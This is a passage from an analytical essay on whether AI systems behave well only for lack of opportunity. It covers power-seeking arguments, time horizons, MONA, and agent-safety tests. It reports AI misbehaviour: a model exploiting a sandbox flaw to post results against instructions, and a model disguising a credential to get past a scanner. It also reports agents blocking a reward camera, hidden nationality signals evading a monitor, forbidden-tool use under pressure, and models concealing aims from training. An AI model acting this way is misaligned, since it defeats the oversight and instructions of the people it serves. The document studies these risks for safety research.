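Turner had separately argued that a trained system need not aim at its reward. The 2022 paper fits that view because it treats retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting system. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be easier to retarget, since a useful method can produce systems for many different tasks. If they are right, most tasks developers could train a system for would favor keeping options open.

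This theorem is of limited use for judging whether an AI behaves well only because it lacks opportunity. It helps predict what a training method would produce across many possible targets. But a developer about to grant a permission has one trained system, with whatever objective it happened to learn, and can't tell from the theorem whether that system is typical.

### Does usefulness lead to pursuit?

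In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices this makes more likely than chance. He finds that such an agent would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its current desires, and choices that give it more options later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources.

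Gallow argues, in part, that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take to earn it, and he might well fail. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would only delay the delivery.

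Gallow disputes the common claim that resources would cost a superintelligent system very little. He argues that a cost is something an agent does not want, so we can't assume the system's costs are low without assuming something about its desires. He adds that having more options is not always an advantage, since choosing among them takes longer and others may resent the agent for having them.

His argument is stronger for systems that must acquire resources themselves than for systems that receive them from an operator. Someone who would never work to become a billionaire would still spend an inheritance. When a company gives an AI a larger budget or new permissions, the AI doesn't have to work to acquire them, and the remaining question is whether they would help it achieve its objective.

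Others have replied that Gallow's results still support part of the original idea. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how agents treat the possibility of human override, points out that he still finds a bias toward having more choices later. It concedes that the size of the bias is an open question and that his analysis does not support a bias toward self-preservation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) also finds "an element of truth" in instrumental convergence, but argues that it may be of little use for prediction, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. A research budget and a network of political contacts, for example, serve different ends. On Tarsney's account, the idea is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

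### Do counts of possible goals predict behavior?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that existing arguments do not establish the third claim, which predictions of catastrophe depend on.

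One of his objections uses an example called Dreamland. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same reasoning most reward functions would lead the agent to enter it. If this is right, developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. But the reasoning may fail because a sophisticated agent would see that the states are much alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

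The retargetability condition is a partial answer, since it counts only changes of setting that redirect the decision. If no training process distinguishes one sheep from another, adding sheep does not add targets. But working out which settings are realistic still requires facts about training that the theorems do not contain.

Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had the rearranged goals. He would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. Swapping the values he gives to these outcomes describes someone who would do the reverse, but that doesn't show he could easily have been that person. If he also had the option to blackmail or murder her, more rearrangements would favor crime, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same could be true of an AI with a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonably good training data.

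This objection weakens any estimate that treats goals as equally likely, but it does not show that a particular system's training has prepared it for a particular new option. Thorstad's upbringing taught him what was wrong with robbery long before he had the chance to commit it. An AI's training may prepare it equally well for a new permission, or hardly at all, depending on how closely the permission resembles cases the AI has already met.

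### Do keys and chests carry over to language models?

Thorstad accepts that a simple agent in a game that gives points for opening chests might learn to value keys for their own sake. He thinks this is much less likely for a language model trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge, and he expects such errors to become rarer and milder as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of situations. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would collect keys without opening chests. It answered that this would be counterproductive because the points come from chests. It also refused a suggestion that it infect everyone alive with tumors to speed up cancer research.

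Langosco and colleagues report that the original agent opened chests but put off the last of them until it had collected the keys, so Thorstad overstates their finding when he describes the agent as ignoring chests. His broader point still holds, since a small network trained only on mazes has no other source of information about what keys are for.

The GPT-4o answers are weak evidence about what a model would do with real access. The Hugging Face incident and METR's tests of o3 both showed that a model can know what people want and still do something else. In both cases the model exploited a score, possibly out of habits that training had rewarded, so neither case shows a language model making the same error as the key-collecting agent. Both also fall far short of the permanent disempowerment Thorstad asks about.

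The CoinRun result supports the view that varied training helps, at least where the training includes the relevant situation. An AI that controls a large budget or other users' permissions for the first time is in a similar position to the maze agent in its first maze with many keys. Unlike the maze agent, the AI may have been trained on a lot of text about honest administrators, but training has never corrected how it uses such powers itself.

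### When extra resources change the best action

The useful parts of both sides of this debate fit into one inequality. Let v be the value, by the system's own objective, of its best plan with the resources it has, and w the value of its best plan with more. Let p be the chance that an attempt to get them succeeds, and c the cost of trying. If a failed attempt leaves the old plan available, the system should try to get the resources when:

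p × (w − v) > c

Suppose an AI system's best plan is worth 10 to it with its current resources and 15 with additional ones, and an attempt to get those resources has an 80% chance of success. The expected gain is 0.8 × (15 − 10) = 4, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its drawbacks, measured on the same scale, total less than 4. If an operator grants the resources, the system gets them with certainty and without effort or risk, so any plan worth more than 10 is enough to change what it does. The change need not be harmful. A system whose objective matches its developers' would also use extra computing power if it helped with the task. Longer time horizons can make additional resources more valuable, because the system has more time to use them.

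**Satiable objectives.** An objective is satiable if, past some point, achieving more of it adds no value. In a maze with three chests, an agent that wants to open chests needs only three keys, while an agent that values keys themselves always gains from having another. In the milk example, extra resources would not get the milk delivered any sooner, so w is no greater than v.

An AI with a goal that can be fully met may still keep using more resources, because it can't be sure it has met the goal. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) recounts Nick Bostrom's argument about an AI that has to make one million paperclips. The AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps making more to be safe. If the goal is exactly one million, it might devote ever more resources to counting.

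However, the possible gain shrinks as the AI becomes more certain of success. If success is worth 1 and the AI is already 99.9 percent sure of it, further action can add at most 0.001 to the expected value. The AI will stop if its objective subtracts more than that for every further step. If the objective subtracts nothing for acquiring resources or causing side effects, the AI has no reason to stop. A developer who relies on a satiable objective therefore also has to make sure that the system applies some penalty for continuing.

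**Costly acquisition.** The same paper notes that a paperclip-making AI would not start with any special ability to take resources from others. The paper assumes that power has a cost, and that each additional unit costs at least as much as the one before. Suppose the units cost 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and each is worth 6 to the AI. It buys only three, because the fourth would cost 7. If each were worth 20, it would buy ten. Rising costs therefore limit how much power the AI acquires, but they may not stop it from acquiring some, and the limit rises if the AI finds a cheaper way to acquire it.

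**Internal constraints.** Thorstad says he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that states may seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they care at least somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want some power but not enough to seek human extinction.

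How well such a constraint holds depends on its form. If harm to others counts as −20 in the system's objective, a harmful plan otherwise worth 15 falls to −5, so the system chooses honest work worth 10. But a harmful plan otherwise worth 40 falls only to 20, and the system chooses it over honest work. If the constraint instead rules out harmful plans altogether, increasing w makes no difference, as long as the system recognizes the plan as harmful. With few resources, the two systems behave identically because neither has a harmful plan worth 40.

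### Why a system may leave a new option unused

A system may also ignore a new option because the option is irrelevant to its objective. In the CoinRun tests, the agent could always reach the misplaced coin but generally ran past it. Langosco and colleagues examined the part of the network that estimates future reward and found that its estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. Here the developers wanted the agent to take the option it ignored. If they had added something harmful that was equally irrelevant to running right, the agent would probably have run past that too, for reasons unrelated to safety.

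In other cases the system has not found the option. Turner and colleagues observe that every reader is able to pick a winning lottery ticket, because some sequence of movements would do it, but that it would be odd to say readers have the power to win the lottery. In an environment they describe, an agent has 10 to the power of 10 billion actions in every state. If it goes left, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

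An agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions that lead to more outcomes on the right. It knows of only two outcomes on the left and one on the right, so with random goals it goes left two times out of three. An agent that knows about all five outcomes goes right three times out of five. A developer who gave the first agent access to the right-hand side might see it go there only a third of the time, but that could change as soon as somebody told the agent which two actions to try.

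## How do episode length and time horizon limit which objectives show?

Giving a system more time also gives it more options, because some plans cost something at first and pay off only later. Suppose a system earns 1 per step by working. Alternatively, it could spend its first 10 steps gathering resources, earn nothing while it does so, and then earn 1.5 per step. If it has N steps in total, gathering is the better plan when:

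1.5 × (N − 10) > N

Gathering earns more than working only if the run is longer than 30 steps. In a 20-step run, gathering earns 15 and working earns 20. In a 40-step run, gathering earns 45 and working earns 40.

If every run lasts 20 steps and the resources disappear at the end, a system that wants resources only as a means to its final goal will never gather any. It will look uninterested in them whatever that goal is, and its developers can't tell from its record what it would do with 40 steps.

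A system's time horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its choices, which is different from how much time it has. A system that has 40 steps but only ever counts the next 20 will still start work immediately, because gathering looks like a loss of 5.

### How training sets the horizon

In basic policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, each action becomes more or less likely in proportion to its return. The return on the action at time t is:

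G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at time t, and γ is the discount rate, as in the power-seeking theorems. A low γ has much the same effect as a short run. If the system in the example could continue forever, working would return 20 and gathering about 18 at a γ of 0.95. At a γ of 0.99, they would return 100 and about 136. The plans break even at a γ of about 0.96, so a system with a lower γ would never gather resources, even with unlimited time.

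Redwood Research distinguishes systems that seek the return on their current action from systems that seek reward on the whole episode. These systems can behave differently when different actions earn separate rewards. A system might also seek reward beyond the episode, for example for every copy of the same model. Suppose a coding agent can write notes that lower its own episode's reward by 1 and raise the next episode's by 5. Only a system that seeks reward beyond the episode has a reason to write them.

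So it matters where an episode ends, which isn't always where the conversation ends. Redwood Research treats an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If developers reward a model separately for finding mistakes in its own work, the review is a new episode, even if it comes right after the work. If several conversations together determine one reward, they form one episode.

### Two meanings of "episode"

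In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two concepts that people often confuse. The "incentivized episode" is the span after an action over which training actively penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this span can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens later can affect an update, but it may be much shorter. The "intuitive episode" is a unit that developers find natural and reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

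The episode that developers define can differ from the one that training incentivizes. Suppose that each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and its developers call each day an episode. If training teaches the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which simple agents trained with policy gradients learned to take the 1. But some agents trained with Q-learning, a method that tracks the average reward following each action, gave almost 90 percent of the time.

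Q-learning can have this effect even when it ignores rewards on later days. An agent that usually gives will usually receive 10 as a result of giving the day before, so giving has a high average reward. If the agent takes the 1 mostly after days when it also took the 1, taking has an average near 1. Giving then has the higher average, although on any single day the agent would get more by taking.

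Selection between systems can also lengthen the incentivized episode. Suppose developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games each, then keep the one that does best in the last game. This favors an agent that sacrifices reward in earlier games to improve its chances in the last one, even if the training within each game ignores later games. Carlsmith expects such selection to be much weaker than direct training in many cases, but developers can easily miss it if they look only at the unit they call an episode.

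Training can respond only to consequences within the incentivized episode, but a system can come to value consequences beyond it. A model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If nothing it does in the ten minutes affects how many coins it can collect later, both objectives produce the same behavior and earn the same reward, so the longer-term objective is latent.

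### Three ways to give a system more time

Developers can lengthen training episodes, assign longer tasks at deployment, or add memory that persists between episodes. Each change reveals something different about an AI's objective, though people often describe all three as giving it a "longer horizon". The table applies each change to the system with 20-step episodes.

| Change | Earned by working | Earned by gathering first | What happens |
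|---|---|---|---|
| 40-step episodes in training | 40 | 45 | Training rewards gathering, so the system's objective or habits may change |
| One 40-step task at deployment | 40 | 45 | A system that already aimed at the total for the whole task starts gathering |
| Resources that last through two 20-step episodes | 20 in the first, 40 in both | 15 in the first, 45 in both | Only a system that seeks reward beyond the episode has a reason to gather |

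The clearest test of lack of opportunity is to give the trained system a longer task at deployment, because the system itself stays the same. But a system that has learned a 20-step horizon, or a habit of starting work immediately, would not gather resources on the longer task either.

Memory that lasts across episodes lets us test whether a system's aims extend past the current one. It also creates a less obvious risk, because a system that would never gather resources for a later episode may still use any it finds. A system that seeks only the current episode's reward would use stored resources in the second episode to earn a reward of 30 instead of 20.

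A system may also be mistaken about where its episode ends. Redwood Research considers this a key question about takeover risk, because a system that treats its entire deployment as one long episode can use many more actions to attempt a takeover.

### Which changes encourage goals beyond the episode?

Even month-long training episodes do not directly reward a system for caring about what happens after the month. Carlsmith still thinks they make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A system trained this way would have more practice at predicting and thinking about distant consequences, which could make a long-term goal easier to acquire. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a system already concerned with a month might extend its concern indefinitely, but he doesn't know how to justify it. He considers whether an unlimited goal might be easier to learn, but finds it unclear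 that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

Longer episodes can also make a system dangerous without giving it any goal beyond the episode. A system that seeks reward on a month-long episode has a reason to support an effort to seize the reward process if that effort will succeed within the month. From the outside, the system could look much like a schemer.

Carlsmith sees further risks when developers deliberately use short episodes to instill a long-term goal. For example, a company that wants an AI to maximize the company's profit over the next year can't wait a year for the result of each training attempt. It could instead reward the AI for actions that seem likely to raise profit. The AI might learn to pursue the approval of the people judging it, or it might learn to pursue long-term profit itself, a goal that extends beyond the episode.

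In that case, the length of the training episode no longer limits how far ahead the AI learns to think. An evaluator's judgments are also less precise than real results. The evaluator might correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years, but miss the harm the plan will do to others. If the evaluator can't tell two long-term goals apart, training may instill the wrong one.

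Giving a finished model a longer task or a memory does not train a new goal into it, though it may give an existing goal more opportunity to affect its behavior. Carlsmith suggests that developers may build long-running agents this way from trained components, because training directly on long-term results is slow. He expects such agents to pose some of the same risks.

Overall, Carlsmith estimates about a 25 percent chance that certain advanced AIs would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later. The estimate applies to goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human systems that understand their situation and that developers have trained with ordinary methods on varied, long-horizon tasks. He thinks training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk.

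In 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made a related argument to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. He expects reinforcement learning to cover "a week or a month at most", so by default he predicts that systems will learn to seek a high score over that period. Taking over the world would usually require a much longer-term goal. He acknowledges that deception learned on short tasks might extend to long ones, and says he knows of no argument that rules this out.

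### Would a reward-seeker care about later episodes?

Reward-seekers are a special case because the same goal can have a narrow or a broad scope. An on-episode reward-seeker wants reward for the current episode only. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might want reward for all copies that share its parameters or for every model with the same name.

Some features of training could favor the broader scope. The text that language models learn from often refers to an AI by name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers may train a model to have the same character in every conversation. A model that begins to seek reward after such training might therefore include other copies in its idea of itself. One experiment offers a little support for this. Researchers trained a model to reward hack, then had it write instructions for a classifier that detects reward hacking. The model tried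 to weaken the instructions, though nobody would use the classifier on that episode. Because this model was trained to misbehave, the result is weak evidence about ordinary models.

Training discourages a model from seeking reward beyond the current episode only when episodes affect one another. Suppose a model exploits a test in one episode and can earn reward for confessing in another. An on-episode reward-seeker confesses, but a beyond-episode reward-seeker might stay silent, because a confession could lead the developers to fix the test and so reduce later rewards. Staying silent would lose it the reward for confessing, so training would discourage this behavior. Similarly, if copies of a model share a programming project but earn reward for separate subtasks, a copy loses reward by neglecting its own subtask to help another.

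If training contains no such interactions, a beyond-episode reward-seeker can't act on its broader aim, so training has no opportunity to correct it. The aim can then survive without any deception. If the interactions are common, training may narrow the aim to the current episode. The system might instead learn to hide its aim by accepting smaller rewards elsewhere to avoid modification, which would make it a kind of schemer.

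Pressure for speed also favors objectives limited to the current episode, since thinking about later episodes takes effort without increasing the current reward. Developers' own testing may favor objectives that extend beyond the episode, because a model that seeks reward only in the current episode has no incentive to pass those tests.

One tentative estimate published in 2026, based on these considerations, covers near-future systems that are reward-seekers. It assigns 55 percent to on-episode reward-seekers, 25 percent to beyond-episode reward-seekers that protect their aim from training, and 20 percent to beyond-episode reward-seekers that do not. The figures are personal judgments, and they do not measure how likely a system is to be a reward-seeker. They also depend on the expectation that training episodes will soon interact more than they have so far.

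### A sealed room and a short horizon

Developers might also use a short horizon to remove a system's reasons for seeking power. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a theoretical agent on this principle. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

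The agent chooses actions only to maximize reward in the current episode, and the operator stays in a closed room until that episode ends. The agent might persuade the operator to do something outside the room, but by the time the operator can leave, the agent has already received all the reward it is trying to maximize. Outside power is therefore useless to the agent, even if it can work out exactly how to get it. The design needs both the closed room and the short horizon. If the agent also maximized reward in later episodes, it would have a reason to influence what the operator does outside. If the room were open, the agent could gain outside power before the episode ended.

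As with the magic box, the agent's experience may not show whether its reward is the value the operator types or the value stored in the computer's memory. If the agent favored the second hypothesis, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside that would change the episode's stored value after the episode ended.

Cohen and colleagues try to rule out this hypothesis by making the agent favor models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks events outside. If so, and if the memory penalty is severe enough, the agent will probably settle on harmless models eventually. The proof does not cover its behavior before then.

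Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who guides its exploration. But no real computer could run the agent, because it must consider models of the entire world. The agent could also give the operator convincing but wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this a dangerous failure, because people could keep adjusting the system until it worked.

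### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A more practical design comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one and neither would be enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the early action because the later reward is part of its return. MONA adjusts each action using only:

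immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0 and relying on the overseer for foresight. David Lindner, one of the designers, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the system still gets rewarded for good long-term plans, but only if people understand them.

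Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not its future states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards for each step. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, which made the program easy to write. This model earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The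 MONA model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on the held-back tests.

In the second setting, the same language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. When the model was trained with MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality.

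The third setting varied the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, which increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained with a horizon of one step and accurate approval delivered a single box, as intended. Agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera.

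The agent could reach the boxes and the camera at every horizon. The short horizon worked by removing the reward for using them in a sequence. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do its task well. Even with very noisy approval, there was a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

MONA's benefit also depended on where the approval came from. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed the task, and the result determined the approval. The hidden signals about nationality returned, because the model could now earn approval by sending signals the frozen copy would act on.

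Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, so developers must keep each step small enough to evaluate. They also acknowledge that an AI trained with MONA misses good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance, such as "Move 37", a surprising move that helped the AI system AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they think monitoring for reward hacking is a better first response.

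MONA also doesn't guarantee that a system will have a short horizon. It removes one incentive to plan reward hacks, but a model might have learned long-term aims elsewhere. Redwood Research notes that MONA could also produce a mixture of other motives instead of a system that seeks the return on each action. If so, the system might still act on those motives when it gets a longer task.

### A model that kept trying

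OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their isolated environment. The new model often kept trying, and some of its behavior had not appeared in OpenAI's existing tests.

In one test, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the challenge's instructions were to submit them to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then used it to make the GitHub submission. Earlier models had failed to find a weakness and given up on submitting.

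The submission depended partly on an hour of searching, so a shorter test might have shown only failed attempts. But the new model may also have been more skilled, and its training may have made it more persistent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. The model's objective is also unclear, because it was following one of two conflicting instructions and may simply have been trying to complete the challenge.

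In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces, and put them back together when the program ran. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The model evidently knew about the restriction, so forgetting doesn't explain what it did. A strong drive to solve the assigned problem explains the behavior without a longer-term goal.

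OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, since each action can look acceptable by itself. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, which suggests that forgetting had caused some of the misbehavior. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

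OpenAI says that such models may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks, but it does not say how long their training episodes were. Its account is therefore not evidence for or against Shah's prediction about what a model learns from episodes of a week or a month.

### Are errors on long tasks systematic?

If a system pursues the wrong objective, repeated attempts at the same task should tend to go wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study with contributors from Anthropic, measured how far this is true. They divided error into two parts:

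error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as choosing the same wrong answer each time. Variance is the inconsistent part, such as choosing a different answer on each attempt. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75 percent.

They gave the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each, to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to one question about being disconnected.

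Hägele and colleagues found that, across all the tasks and leading models they studied, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. These questions tended to be harder, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate.

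That comparison doesn't show that extra time causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer after it has become confused. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell, though the effect was smaller. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, their incoherence stayed the same or rose, but the results were noisy.

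Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may sometimes resemble industrial accidents and are less likely to involve consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Their results are better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about latent objectives, because most of these tasks offered no way to serve such an objective better than by answering correctly. Error-incoherence is also a proportion, so even if random mistakes make up 90 percent of a system's error, the other 10 percent could include a consistent and serious failure.

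### Telling drift from a latent objective

Long tasks can produce misbehavior even when a system has no hidden objective. If a system has a 0.1 percent chance of ignoring an instruction at each step, it has about a 2 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps, but about a 63 percent chance in 1,000. A developer who had seen only short tasks might think the system had changed, though its error rate per step was the same.

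The timing of the misbehavior can help distinguish a latent interest in resources from drift. In the opening example, a system with 40 steps should gather resources at the start, because after the first 10 steps it has too little time left to benefit from them. Testers could tell the system in advance whether it has 20 or 40 steps, then compare its first few actions. If it believes them, a latent interest in resources should appear before many errors accumulate. Gathering that begins near the end of either run fits drift better. Since an aligned system might also gather resources that help with its task, the test should use resources that are useful for something other than the task.

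Testers could also repeat the original instructions partway through. If the system had forgotten them, its behavior should improve. If it is knowingly pursuing something else, the reminder should make less difference, unless the system takes it as a sign that somebody is watching.

Memory complicates these tests because a system's objective might change during a long deployment. Redwood Research suggests that a system with mostly short-term aims and a slight interest in the long term could come to care more about the long term as it reflects, since a wish for immediate reward gives it little reason to preserve that wish. The change could spread to other copies through shared notes. To check whether the notes are necessary, testers could run a fresh copy for the same amount of time without them. If it develops the same long-term goal, the notes were not necessary, and the tendency was probably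 present when the deployment began.

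## What happened when AI agents were given tools and wider access?

Tools change a system's options more abruptly than extra time does. With a web browser, a language model can place orders, fill in forms and contact strangers. Testers can compare a model's behavior with and without such tools, though adding a tool usually changes the model's instructions too.

### From a chat window to a browser

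In 2024, Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues introduced BrowserART, which tests whether models that control a web browser will carry out harmful requests. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that GPT-4o carried out 12 percent of harmful requests in chat, but 74 percent when it was acting as a browser agent and testers made the requests directly. With a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, the figure reached 100 percent.

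The survey describes similar results from 2025. Chiang and colleagues tested a safety-trained model that refused every malicious task when used on its own. When they built a web agent on the same model, the agent did not refuse 46.6 percent of the tasks. Saha and colleagues found that turning a model into a coding agent made attacks on its safety training 1.6 times as successful on average.

Lack of opportunity doesn't explain the refusals in chat well. A chat model can't place an order, but it can agree to help, and GPT-4o usually didn't. Its safety training probably taught it to refuse requests that looked like harmful chat messages. A browser task looks different because the model sees long instructions and the contents of web pages, and it answers with commands instead of prose. If a model given the agent's instructions agreed to more harmful requests even with the browser disconnected,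 the change in format would be responsible for the increase.

These tests also provide little evidence about a model's own objective, because a user requested the harmful behavior. A model that always followed instructions would fail them too.

### Offering a model a forbidden tool

A different kind of test gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful shortcut that nobody has asked it to take. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did this in 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself and acquiring resources. The harmful tools were simulated, so a model could choose one even if it lacked the skill to carry out the harmful act itself.

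In each scenario, the model has a safe tool and a harmful tool. Its instructions state that either would complete the task, but they forbid the harmful one by name and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool fails every time. An error message attributes the failure to the system behind the tool, so the model has no reason to keep correcting its request.

If the model doesn't use the harmful tool, it receives up to 12 messages that put it under growing pressure. The six kinds of pressure are deadlines, financial losses, shortages of resources, threats to replace the model, promises of more power, and assurances that nobody is watching closely. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point. Sehwag and colleagues also repeated the test after giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, without changing its function or the warnings.

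| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models answered "no" over 99 percent of the time on average. Ignorance of the rule therefore doesn't explain the results, and general ability doesn't either, since it had almost no correlation with the scores. The models most often justified using the harmful tool by saying they needed it to finish the task.

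The table doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because models under pressure also get more chances to use the harmful tool. A model under no pressure has at most 12 turns in which to use it, while a model that receives all 12 pressure messages has up to 156. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same 3.7 percent chance of using the tool at each of the 13 levels, it would use it in about 39 percent of scenarios. Its actual score was twice that, so the messages or the repeated failures must have had an effect. The same calculation for o3 gives 25 percent, well above its actual score of 10.5 percent, so extra chances alone could account for its increase. A control group that received 12 neutral messages would separate the effect of pressure from that of the extra turns.

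PropensityBench doesn't vary access, because the harmful tool is available in every condition. Without pressure, access alone was usually not enough to lead models to use the tool. Six of the 12 models used it in fewer than 8 percent of scenarios, even though the safe tool was broken. Some of the pressure messages describe greater autonomy or weaker oversight, but they don't grant new permissions. A direct test of access would keep the task and instructions the same and add permissions one at a time, such as reading files, then changing them, then using the internet.

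It would also help to know what the models do when the safe tool works. A model whose only goal is to finish its task would then have no reason to use the harmful one. If it used the harmful tool anyway, that would suggest it had a goal the safe tool could not serve.

### A misaligned goal and a missing constraint

An agent may do harm because it wants something its developers don't want. It may also want exactly what they asked for and give no weight to the harm it does along the way. Suppose an agent has to retrieve a piece of data from a practice network, but the exercise is broken and the intended method fails. The agent can reach the internet, and has these options:

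| Action | Task value | Harm to outsiders | Resources gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that the exercise is broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break into an outside company to get the data | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Take over the company's computers for other uses | 0 | 50 | 15 |

An agent that maximizes task value minus harm reports the problem. An agent with a missing constraint counts only task value, so it breaks into the company. An agent with a misaligned goal also counts resources, so it takes over the company's computers.

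Now suppose the exercise works, and the intended method is worth 10 and takes less effort than a break-in. The agent with the missing constraint uses the intended method and looks aligned. The agent that wants resources still takes over the computers, because 15 is more than 10. If the network has no connection to the outside world, all three agents use the intended method.

Lack of opportunity can therefore hide either a missing constraint or a goal that the agent is prepared to pursue against instructions. An agent with a missing constraint is also pseudo-aligned in the broad sense used here, since it leaves out something its developers care about. If the agent follows instructions, stating the limit can supply the missing constraint, but it won't remove the second kind of fault. Anthropic calls it "agentic misalignment" when a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions,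 for example by protecting another model.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

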